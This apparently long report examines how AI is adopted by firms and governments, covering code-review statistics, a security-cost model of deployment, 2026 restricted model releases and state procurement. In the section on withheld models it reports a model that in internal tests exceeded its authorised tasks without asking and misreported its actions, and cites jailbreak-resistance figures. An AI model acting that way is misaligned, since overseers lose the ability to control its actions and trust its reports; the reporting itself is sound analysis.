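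Much of the pressure moved to code review. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company relied on AI for much of the extra work, and the share of pull requests that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and human reviewers commented on 21 percent, down from 39. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though this measure misses many kinds of defect.

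The company had unusually good conditions for AI, including unlimited access to the tools, so He and colleagues consider their result an upper bound rather than an industry average. Adoption was not random, and other statistical methods gave increases as low as 14 percent. Counting pull requests also doesn't show whether customers got better software. Over nine months, the company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month.

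Less human review also occurs outside this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects from AI developers and other organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with which contributors use AI than with how people treat AI-assisted code. For contributors who ran fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

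### New firms, rivals and AI that does the integration

A new firm can organise itself around AI without having to get an existing claims department to accept cuts. David noticed a similar pattern with electricity, which spread early in fast-growing industries that were building new factories anyway. A study by He and colleagues found that AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, compared with a statistically uncertain 12 percent in older ones. The newer repositories also used more modern programming languages, so age may not be the whole reason. Anthropic's heavy use of agents shows that a young company can work this way, but Anthropic is not a typical young company. A new insurer would still need capital, licences and customers, and the app marketplaces suggest that making more products is easier than getting people to use them.

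Established firms might have to redesign their operations if rivals that had already done so offered lower prices or better service. The software studies don't show whether this is happening, because they measure developers' output and not whether one company takes customers from another. Bonney and colleagues found a link between broader AI use and better performance, but AI may not be the cause. The evidence for pressure from rivals is therefore weaker than the evidence that AI raises output on particular tasks.

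More evidence suggests that AI can take over some of the work of integration and checking. Hadfield and Koh mention OpenAI's Operator, an agent released in January 2025 that uses a web browser by clicking, typing and scrolling. Such an agent can work with a firm's existing software without an engineer having to connect the two. The autonomous agents in Demirer and colleagues' study prepared complete pull requests, a job that autocomplete left to people. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI reviewed most pull requests within months of the new target. This shows that a firm may accept AI review, but it doesn't prove that AI review is as good as human review.

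It also matters whether the gains come from better models or more experienced users. Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Claude Code soon after its release and found that their output rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model, which suggests that some obstacles will disappear as AI improves. At the company He and colleagues studied, output rose with accumulated use, which fits the idea that people have to learn new ways of working. But that company adopted AI more heavily just as new models were coming out, so He and colleagues could not separate the two effects.

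The cost of rebuilding is more likely to delay wide use than to prevent it, because a firm pays most of it once and new firms can avoid much of it. The cost of adapting AI to each workplace should also fall as agents learn to use ordinary software and suppliers serve whole industries. That cost could still keep AI out of rare tasks in small firms for a long time, though each of these tasks is worth little by definition.

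Checking is different because it has to be repeated for every piece of work. It could set a lasting limit wherever mistakes are expensive and only people can find them. But it would keep AI use narrow only if checking took almost as long as doing the work. A lawyer who used to spend an hour on each contract and now spends 15 minutes checking it can produce at most four times as many. If most office workers reached that limit, AI use would not be narrow.

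## Could a more capable system be used less?

Security might be a reason for a firm to use a better AI system less than a worse one. Expensive chips, the cost of rebuilding and the time that checking takes can all stop a firm from using AI widely, but they don't favor the worse system. An attacker who takes control of a clinic's AI agent causes a small problem if the agent only drafts replies to patients, but a far larger one if it can also read medical records, change prescriptions and pay invoices. Yet those powers make the agent worth more than a drafting tool.

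*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) works out when this danger would lead a firm to use AI less because it had improved. The paper is theoretical and contains no observations of firms doing so.

### The firm's choice

In Choi's model, a firm chooses how widely to deploy AI (α) and how much to spend on protecting it (d). It takes three other quantities as given:

- θ is the AI system's capability, which determines how much value each unit of deployment produces.
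- λ is loss severity, the damage that follows if an attack succeeds. It is low if the firm keeps its data in separate compartments and limits what each system can reach. It is high if an intruder can move around freely or the firm would face heavy legal penalties.
- μ is organisational readiness. Standard processes, redesigned work and trained staff make AI more useful without giving an intruder more to damage.

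The firm's profit from AI is:

profit = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α / (α + d)] × λαθ − d

The first term is the value AI produces, and α²/2 is the rising cost of fitting it into more of the organisation. The fraction in square brackets is the probability that an attack succeeds. It rises with deployment, because every agent and connection gives attackers another way in, and falls with security spending. The damage from a successful attack is λαθ.

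The key assumption is that θ belongs in the damage term. Choi assumes that a firm gets the value of a stronger system only by giving it more authority exposure, meaning data access, reach across workflows and power to act. The danger to the firm comes from this exposure rather than from capability alone. In the basic model, exposure grows in proportion to capability because the firm's controls have not kept up.

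To find the best level of deployment, start with security spending. The firm keeps spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly a dollar. If λθ is greater than 1, that happens at:

d = α(√(λθ) − 1)

An attack then succeeds with probability 1/√(λθ), which leaves an expected loss of α√(λθ). Adding the security spending gives a total security cost of α(2√(λθ) − 1). When this replaces the last two terms of the profit equation, profit is highest at:

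α* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

(If λθ is 1 or less, protection is not worth buying and the best level is μ + θ(1 − λ).)

A small improvement in capability raises the value of each unit of deployment by the same amount, but raises the security cost by √(λ/θ) times that amount. When θ is below λ, the cost rises faster than the value, so the firm deploys less. Deployment is lowest when θ equals λ and rises again beyond that point.

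The table gives the best level of deployment as capability improves, assuming λ is 16 and μ is 30. In the last column, the firm's controls hold exposure at its starting level, so a stronger system can do no more damage than the first one.

| Capability (θ) | No security risk | Exposure grows with capability | Exposure held at its starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 24 | 24 |
| 4 | 34 | 19 | 27 |
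| 16 | 46 | 15 | 39 |
| 36 | 66 | 19 | 59 |

When capability goes from 1 to 4, each unit of deployment produces 3 more in value but costs 8 more to secure, so deployment falls by 5. From 16 to 36, value rises by 20 and the security cost by only 16, so deployment recovers by 4. (Deployment here is an index of how widely the firm uses AI. A value of 24 does not mean 24 percent of its tasks.)

As the system improves, the probability that an attack succeeds falls from 1 in 4 at the start to 1 in 16 when θ is 16. But to achieve this, the firm has to raise its security spending from 72 to 225 while using AI less.

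Using AI less widely also doesn't have to reduce the total value of the work it does. In this example, the 15 units of deployment at θ = 16 produce about 27 percent more value before security costs than the 24 units at θ = 1, but the firm's profit after those costs is 61 percent lower.

### Keeping the old system

A firm that could choose would keep the weaker system rather than accept that loss of profit. Choi calls this the sandboxing trap, and it covers a wider range of capability than the fall in deployment does. In the example, a firm with a system of capability 1 should refuse every upgrade until capability passes 49, because deployment doesn't rise above 24 again until then, and profit rises with it. At a capability of 36, further improvements would already increase deployment, but the firm would still be better off with the old system.

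So deployment would drop from 24 to 15 only if something forced the firm to upgrade, such as the supplier retiring the old model. Otherwise firms would keep using old AI systems after much better ones had come out, which could easily look like inertia.

The firm could also use the stronger system but give it no more authority than the old one had. Replacing the model behind a drafting tool doesn't require giving that tool access to the payment system. Choi accepts that narrow tools working on restricted data add little risk, and suggests that firms might move towards uses that need less authority. Such uses are mostly point solutions. A system solution, such as the insurer's flood-prevention service, needs AI that can see customers' data and act across several departments. Weak controls would therefore hold back the redesign of firms much more than they would hold back better tools for single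 tasks, which is how security risk could contribute to narrow use.

### How much depends on the assumption

Choi does not claim that capability and exposure always rise together. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 74 percent of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary and only 22 percent applied access controls consistently. These figures are evidence of weak controls, but they don't measure whether organisations give stronger systems more authority than weaker ones. According to Choi, no existing dataset records that.

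The survey also fits poorly with the idea that firms are holding back. If three quarters of organisations give agents more authority than their tasks require, many of them are probably less careful than the firm in the model. They may underestimate the risk or expect someone else to bear the loss.

The result depends on how quickly exposure grows. Choi's appendix lets exposure rise with θ^γ, where γ is 1 in the basic model. If γ were 0.5, a fourfold improvement in capability would only double exposure. Deployment in the example would then stay at about 24 when capability reached 4, and rise to 31 at 16 and 47 at 36, so the firm would hardly cut back. If γ were 2, deployment would fall from 24 to 3 when capability reached 4, then soon drop to zero and stay there however much capability improved.

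Choi illustrates the basic model with IBM's 2024 figures for the cost of a data breach in different industries. Choi sets λ to 1 for the global average of $4.88 million, scales each industry's λ from there, and sets μ to 2.

| Industry | Average cost of a breach | λ | Deployment at θ = 0.5 | At θ = 2 | At θ = 5 | Worth upgrading from 0.5 to 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | $3.48 million | 0.71 | 2.15 | 2.62 | 4.23 | Yes |
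| Industrial | $5.56 million | 1.14 | 1.93 | 1.98 | 3.22 | Yes |
| Financial services | $6.08 million | 1.25 | 1.88 | 1.84 | 3.00 | No |
| Healthcare | $9.77 million | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.68 | No |

Only the order of the industries comes from data. In the model, deployment can fall as AI improves only where λ is above 1, and Choi set the world average at exactly 1 for convenience. If healthcare's breach cost had been the benchmark instead, every industry in the table would have a λ of 1 or less and none would reduce deployment. Choi says these numbers are not estimates of actual AI use. The comparison does support the weaker claim that hospitals have more reason for caution than shops. Even in healthcare, deployment is higher at θ = 5 than at the start.

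The model leaves out several things that could change the result in either direction. AI may help firms detect intruders and enforce access rules, which would lower λ as capability improves. Attackers may also get better AI, which would make attacks harder to stop. The firm in the model also has no competitors, but Choi notes that rivals with better controls could push a firm into adopting a stronger system it would otherwise have refused.

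### How the restraint ends

In the basic model, the firm's restraint is temporary for any γ below 2. The value of a better system then eventually grows faster than the cost of securing it, so the restraint ends once capability rises far enough above λ.

Better controls can end it sooner. When capability is 16, cutting λ from 16 to 4 raises deployment from 15 to 31. Raising capability from 16 to 36 with λ still at 16 raises deployment only to 19. A firm in this position would gain more from rebuilding its access controls than from waiting for the next model. If it brought λ down to 1 or less, it would deploy more with every later improvement in AI.

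Rebuilding the controls also costs money, and each further improvement is likely to cost more than the last. Choi shows that a firm may therefore reasonably leave some of the weakness in place, which the paper calls rational security debt. This is a reason to expect the restraint to last for some years in organisations with old, tangled computer systems, but it need not last forever, since a new firm can build its systems with narrow permissions from the start.

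### Who pays when something goes wrong

Loss severity depends on the law as well as on computer systems, because λ includes the penalties and compensation the firm has to pay. Suppose a breach that costs a firm $16 million also costs its customers and partners $9 million. Making the firm liable for their losses as well as its own would raise λ in the example from 16 to 25. Deployment at the four levels of capability would then be 22, 15, 7 and 7 instead of 24, 19, 15 and 19, and would not start to recover until capability passed 25.

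Stricter liability would therefore make firms hold back more and for longer. In the model, this is also right for society, because a firm that ignores other people's losses deploys too much. Choi's illustrative optimal deployment for financial services falls from 1.84 to 0.26 when a regulator can limit deployment but cannot improve the firm's security, assuming that outsiders lose as much as the firm does. Choi favors rules that reduce the damage over caps on AI use. Such rules could require firms to separate data and limit each system's privileges.

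An agent can also cause losses without an attacker. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) mentions security breaches involving experimental AI systems, and such incidents with autonomous agents in 2026 gave firms reason to expect losses of this kind. Choi's equations can be read to cover them too, because an agent that exceeds its instructions does more damage if it has more authority.

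Contracts and courts decide how such a loss is split between the firm that used the agent and the developer that sold it. If the developer has to pay, λ is lower for the customer, who will want to deploy the agent more. The developer then has a stronger reason to restrict what it sells.

### The models that developers held back in 2026

In 2026 three leading developers restricted or withheld a new model, in each case partly because of the model's abilities or behaviour. Anthropic did so first, in April, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. It was concerned that attackers could use the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it wanted defenders to have the model first, through a programme called Glasswing. But in June Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with some limits on particular abilities still in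 place. In November, International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* described Glasswing as giving vetted users access to capabilities that Anthropic's public models might block.

OpenAI restricted some functions of GPT-6 Astra while selling the rest. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, making it the company's first model to receive that rating. A model at this level can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards.

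The general delay was short. Astra went to some organisations on 3 September and was due to reach paying ChatGPT subscribers and outside software developers within days, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the public version could help with defensive work, such as reviewing code for security, but would not create exploits. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first, and vetted defenders were to get them later through an access programme called Daybreak.

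These limits lasted much longer. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research, to a limited number of customers in Daybreak's most permissive tier. Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were among the early users. OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak as a whole, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* adds that NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency and several national agencies also have access to its cyber models.

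GPT-6.1 Astra is the only one of these models that its developer withheld from all customers. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but announced on 28 September that it would not. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks without asking and did not always report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points, as Rai reports.

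Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to paying subscribers and developers. It too reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it was the company's first public system rated "High" for ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI increased monitoring and tightened filters instead of withholding the model. It also said it was working to expand Daybreak, according to Realitatea's *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026).

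Google's restriction was the shortest. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September for members of its Fairwind programme, which vets organisations and gives access only to approved teams, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. The members were governments and trusted partners that needed Google's most advanced cybersecurity models. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reported that Google kept testing Argon for about two weeks, then opened it to developers, businesses and paying subscribers, but not to free users.

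By December 2026, anyone willing to pay could use a recent and very capable general model from each of the three companies. The remaining limits mostly concerned hacking.

### Safety, liability, reputation or chips

Safety concerns explain the limits on Astra better than a shortage of computing power does. A subscriber could ask Astra to write a long program but not an exploit, even if both took the same amount of computing. A company that was only short of chips would have raised its price or limited each customer's use.

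A shortage is also unlikely to explain Argon's two-week delay. When Google opened the model to developers, it charged half the normal price until 30 November, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. Google would have had little reason to offer a discount if it could not serve the customers it attracted. But limited chips and the desire for revenue may well explain why free users had to wait. Safety seems a weaker reason for that wait, because people who pay $20 a month are easier to identify than free users but probably not much less dangerous.

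Claude Mythos Preview is harder to interpret because Anthropic restricted the whole model. The restriction kept the model's hacking skills away from attackers, but it also saved computing power when all the frontier developers were short of it. Either better safeguards or more chips could explain the release of Fable 5 two months later.

None of the three companies cited liability as its reason, though companies rarely would. Some of their rules would help with both safety and liability, because they make misuse less likely and make it easier to establish who was responsible for it. For example, Fairwind members may not share or resell their access, and by default GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests from outside software only if they come from approved networks.

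Reputation could have influenced these decisions. Calling a model too dangerous for general release advertises how good it is, and most of the evidence for GPT-6 Cyber's abilities comes from OpenAI itself. Publicity explains the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra less well, because OpenAI gave up a major launch shortly before its developer conference and had to admit that the new model was more deceptive than the last one. But an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, so a company that cared only about keeping its business customers might have withheld it too.

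These cases are also mixed evidence for Choi's assumption that stronger systems bring larger expected losses. GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than its predecessor, but GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in only 0.07 percent of test runs without its usual safety instructions, compared with 5.51 percent for the weaker GPT-5.6 Cyber. If developers can repeatedly make more capable models that are also much more reliable, customers can give them more authority without a matching increase in risk.

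The developers' safeguards let a company sell a stronger model without selling everything it can do, which makes them a form of the control that ends restraint in Choi's model. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one in twelve still got through this layer of protection. OpenAI also warned that its monitoring might wrongly pause or stop legitimate work, including some long-running agent tasks unrelated to security. Firms have to give agents the most authority for these long tasks, so the safeguards that made a wide release possible may also discourage some of the more ambitious uses.

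A longer restriction would be more likely if the danger came from a model's general ability. Developers can block requests for exploits and still sell nearly everything else, but they have no similar way to remove a tendency to exceed instructions, because it affects every task an agent does. Restrictions also become less useful when others offer the same ability. Some security researchers already complain that the limits on Daybreak's tier for defenders put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, The Vanguard USA reports, citing TechCrunch. If those models catch up with Astra at hacking, the limits will do little to stop attackers and will mainly slow defenders.

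## What do governments want from powerful AI?

Governments were among the first customers for the AI models that developers restricted in 2026. A state has uses for these models that few other customers share, such as planning military operations, sorting intercepted messages, tracing suspects, finding undeclared income, catching false benefit claims and defending official networks. Some of these uses pay off without wider changes. For example, a tax office could spend $5 million on a system and recover $50 million in unpaid tax without reorganising itself. If states wanted powerful AI mainly for tasks like these, their spending and rules could help keep AI use narrow.

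### Why officials might keep AI to a few tasks

Secrecy makes wide use harder. An intelligence agency can't paste intercepted messages into a public chatbot, so it needs a version of the model on secure computers. That version takes time to approve and serves only people with the right clearance. Combining data is also risky. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* gives a hypothetical example from a manager at the software company Broadcom. An AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supplies, equipment readiness and deployments could predict which military units will be in trouble over the next 60 days, even though no single document contains that assessment. An agency worried about this will give each system less data, which will make the system useful for fewer tasks.

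Some abilities are also worth more to a state if nobody else has them. If an intelligence agency's model finds a flaw in a rival's software, the agency can exploit it only until someone else finds it and the rival repairs it. The agency would therefore prefer to be the model's only user. But officials in the same government who protect hospitals and power stations want the owners of those facilities to have the model too, so that they can find and repair flaws in their own software.

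Procurement rules push governments towards buying AI for specified tasks. The four AI companies that won Pentagon awards in 2025 have to compete for task orders, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). Each order pays for a described piece of work, so a use that staff discover halfway through may have to wait for another order. Federal budgeting starts a year and a half before the financial year, so agencies have to guess what AI will be able to do by then, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) that agencies collect lessons from earlier AI purchases and apply them to new ones. The obstacles it found included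 a lack of skilled staff and complicated costs, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies Key Challenges in Federal AI Procurement in New Report*.

Officials also have to explain their decisions. An administrator can trace step by step why an ordinary database wrongly flagged someone for investigation, but Brookings notes that an AI system's reasoning may be hard to explain or reproduce. American agencies have extra duties, such as testing and monitoring, for "high-impact" uses, in which AI is the principal basis for a decision with serious consequences. In April 2026 they had to meet these requirements or stop the use. Because advice may fall outside the rule, agencies have a reason to let AI advise and have an official decide.

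The rule has had less effect than its wording suggests. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing the risks. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact but then decided they were not, often because AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

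Fear of blame may matter as much as law. Suppose a benefits office wrongly rejects 3,000 applications a year and an AI system would reduce that to 2,000. If 50 of the remaining mistakes are absurd ones that no clerk would make, newspapers will report those 50, while the thousand people who got their money will never know that AI helped them. An official worried about her career might turn the system down. Brookings found some support for this in interviews with current and former technologists at eight agencies. The technologists described a risk-averse culture, and those who had expanded pilot projects stressed that a supervisor had explicitly given them room to experiment. But interviews can't show how many useful systems officials turn down for fear of blame.

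### What American agencies use

US civilian agencies publish an annual list of their AI uses. The latest, for 2025, contains 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 uses a year earlier, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings counts 41 agencies and a rise of 69 percent, compared with 105 percent from GovExec's figures. The percentages differ because Brookings starts from a 2024 total of about 2,130, presumably a later and more complete count. GovExec's 56 agencies may include some that had nothing to list beyond ordinary office software.

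Even the lower figure overstates the growth. NASA's reported AI uses rose from 18 to 425, and the agency told FedScoop that the increase came from more complete reporting. Without NASA, the rise from Brookings' starting point would be about 51 percent. In an earlier audit of 11 agencies, GAO found that AI uses had risen from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024 and that generative AI uses had increased ninefold.

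Many of the listed uses are plans or trials. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, about half. Among the uses for which agencies gave a stage, Brookings found that nearly 60 percent were in a pilot or an earlier phase. Agencies had retired about 9 percent, which left roughly a third in regular operation.

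The table shows how many uses served the main public functions of five agencies, according to Brookings.

| Agency | Function | Number of uses | Share of the agency's uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security Administration | Benefits and service delivery | 17 | 52% |
| Department of Justice | Law enforcement | 170 | 54% |
| Department of Homeland Security | Law enforcement | 86 | 36% |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Health and medical services | 166 | 45% |
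| Department of Health and Human Services | Health and medical services | 89 | 20% |

Five large agencies accounted for more than half of all AI uses listed. The average large agency listed 211, and the average small one listed five. For example, the US International Trade Commission, a small trade agency, reported only commercial products in its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026), such as Microsoft's Copilot for drafting documents and sorting email, with at most 100 users for each purpose. GAO has tools built for single jobs, including one that searches audit findings and another that groups public comments by theme, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Use Cases* (2026).

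The list is a poor measure of how broadly the government uses AI, because a chatbot for 10,000 employees and a tool for six auditors each count as one use. A White House budget official said at a FedScoop event that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot in 2025. So the civilian government looks much like the private firms in the surveys, where many employees have general tools but a limited number of tasks depend on them. The list also leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, where the case for narrow, secret use is strongest.

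### What the Pentagon buys

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. CDAO (2025) said the companies would develop AI agents for various missions, and listed warfighting, intelligence and office systems among the areas where it wanted more advanced AI. Breaking Defense (2025) calculated that the four contracts would total $800 million if the Pentagon took up every option, and stressed that the money was for widely available commercial technology rather than special military research by defence contractors.

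These sums are too small to steer companies this large. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), a briefing for Congress. Even if the Pentagon had paid Anthropic the full $200 million in one year, that would have been about 0.4 percent of that revenue.

The Pentagon has since given general AI tools to most of its workforce. Its platform GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The platform had offered Google's Gemini, and in September the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok for 3 million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). This broad access suggests that the military wants AI for more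 than a few secret purposes.

Counting users doesn't measure how much work they do with AI. Most public examples are tools for single tasks. MeriTalk describes an agent that cut one cyber task in an Army division from 100 hours to 15 and a chatbot that helps recruiters find the right waiver for an applicant. AI may play a larger role in secret work. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the Pentagon has not published the full range of its AI uses, although Anthropic has mentioned intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

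Anthropic no longer supplies the Pentagon. It once provided the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*. In February 2026 it refused to drop its bans on using its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. By May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems.

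In August a federal judge in California struck down one of the designations, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reported in November that the designation had cost the company its military contracts. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, partly because the designation also restricts what other defence contractors can use. Yet it raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing in November, so losing the Pentagon as a customer did not cripple it.

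In its dispute with Anthropic, the government wanted to use AI for more things than the company would allow. OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Pentagon worked with OpenAI despite similar limits, so the disagreement with Anthropic was probably also about who should have final authority over how the AI is used.

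The appeals court's reasoning gives armed forces a reason for caution. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court accepted the Pentagon's fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Claude had already refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court also relied on Anthropic's ability to influence the model through training and updates. Any outside developer has that ability. A military that took the danger seriously would either keep commercial models out of its most critical operations or insist on more control over the models.

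### How police contracts in China produced commercial software

Work for the state can also change what AI companies sell to everyone else. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied this effect among Chinese facial-recognition companies in "Data-intensive Innovation and the State" (2023). They matched public contracts to the companies' software releases and separated government software from commercial software.

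A company that wins a police contract gets money and prestige as well as data, and any of these could help it grow. To isolate the effect of data, the economists compared how companies' output changed after contracts with local police forces that had many surveillance cameras, and so supplied much more video for training software, and after contracts with forces that had few. The contracts with the forces that had many cameras led to substantially more commercial software.

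They explain this by noting that a company can reuse data and trained algorithms. Software trained to recognise faces in police video can also help control entry to an office building. This is evidence against the narrow scenario, because the state paid for one sensitive task and the companies then produced more for private customers.

The finding may not carry over fully to today's frontier models. Developers of general models already have huge amounts of data, and they may not be allowed to train commercial products on a military's classified files. In the American contracts, technology mostly moves the other way, from the commercial market to the state. The study also counts software products without measuring how much they changed the economy, and more facial recognition software would still be a fairly narrow use of AI.

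In the companion paper, "AI-tocracy" (2023), the three economists and Andrew Kao ask whether facial recognition and autocratic rule strengthen each other. They add records of protests and other unrest across China. Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their area, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won these contracts then developed more software for both government and commercial customers and became more likely to export. The economists found no measurable harm to companies without contracts.

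A government that buys AI for political control may therefore keep buying it as long as it fears unrest, regardless of what happens to productivity. This single use could last and be narrowly transformative in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's sense. But the same contracts also helped spread the technology to private customers and other countries.

### Why states also want wide use

Finance ministries have a direct interest in wide use of AI because it would raise tax revenue. If a government collects 30 percent of GDP in taxes and that share stays the same, the 1.6 percent GDP gain in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario would bring in about 0.5 percent of GDP a year, and the 8.3 percent gain in their substantial scenario about 2.5 percent. The share might fall if AI moved income from wages to profits, which many countries tax more lightly. A state that reserved AI for its own agencies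 would give up most of this extra revenue.

Military rivalry also gives states a reason to want AI used widely, because a larger economy can pay for more soldiers, ships and chips. A government that kept AI out of its factories while a rival used it in all of its own would gradually lose the advantage it was trying to protect. Voters give governments a reason to use AI in public services too, because they notice hospitals, schools and tax offices more than intelligence analysis.

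AI companies encourage these hopes, as OpenAI does by recommending country programmes to close the "capability overhang". Estonia, for instance, announced a plan in 2025 to give 20,000 secondary-school students and 3,000 teachers access to AI tools, starting that September. A state that joins such a programme buys broad access, but giving students a chatbot does not by itself change how a school works.

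American civilian agencies have moved in the same direction, even with Anthropic. On 27 October 2026 the company announced a government-wide agreement with a 40 percent discount on use and no minimum spend, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. The agreement covers all three branches of the federal government as well as state, local and tribal governments. Anthropic says that about 500 public bodies use Claude and that federal civilian agencies' use has grown about twentyfold in a year. Paying by use should also tie purchases less closely to specified tasks, because staff can try a new use without waiting for another contract.

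### Could a government keep the strongest systems for itself?

A government could try to buy exclusive access to the strongest models, but it would have to replace the revenue the developer lost by turning away other customers. Anthropic's revenue of $47 billion a year is 235 times the ceiling of its Pentagon award. The government would also need similar deals with every other company that had a comparable model.

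It would be cheaper for a government to give AI companies orders. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to keep two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, then restored them after the department lifted the restriction on 30 June. The order showed that a government can take a frontier model off the market within days, though it did not reserve the models for the state, since Americans could legally have kept using them.

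It also showed some of the drawbacks. Businesses lost tools they had just started using, and the Congressional Research Service cites reports that other countries renewed their efforts to depend less on American technology. If foreign customers and investors expect more such orders, they will put more money into rival models, and the government giving the orders will have less control over the technology.

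Governments find it easier to restrict access to part of a system than to all of it. Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government, released Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 stayed on sale to the public. A government could also commission a secret model for its own use, but this would not keep AI out of the wider economy unless the government also stopped companies from selling comparable models.

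### What a state could gain by limiting itself

A state with much stronger AI than its rivals might have reason to hold back for its own security. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider the risk that other countries will come to believe that AI would soon let the United States threaten their survival, and attack first while they still can. The United States could make such a war less likely by showing convincingly that it would not use AI in this way.

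The logic is easiest to see with numbers. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival that starts a preventive war loses c, and one that waits and falls victim to the stronger state loses a larger amount, V. If the rival thinks this will happen with probability p, it does better by attacking when:

p × V > c

Suppose V is 100 and c is 20, so the rival attacks if p is above 20 percent. If it thinks the United States has a 50 percent chance of gaining overwhelming power and a 60 percent chance of then abusing it, p is 30 percent and the rival attacks. If visible limits persuade the rival that the chance of abuse is only 30 percent, p falls to 15 percent and it waits, so the United States can prevent the attack without removing all doubt.

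But an aggressive state would make the same promises while preparing to break them. Suppose such a state would gain 100 by using its power against the rival. The table shows what it would receive once it had that power, depending on the penalty it had attached to its promise.

| Cost attached to the promise | Result if it breaks the promise | Result if it keeps the promise | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
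| 30, only if it breaks the promise | 70 | 0 | Breaks it |
| 120, only if it breaks the promise | −20 | 0 | Keeps it |
| 120, whatever it does | −20 | −120 | Breaks it |

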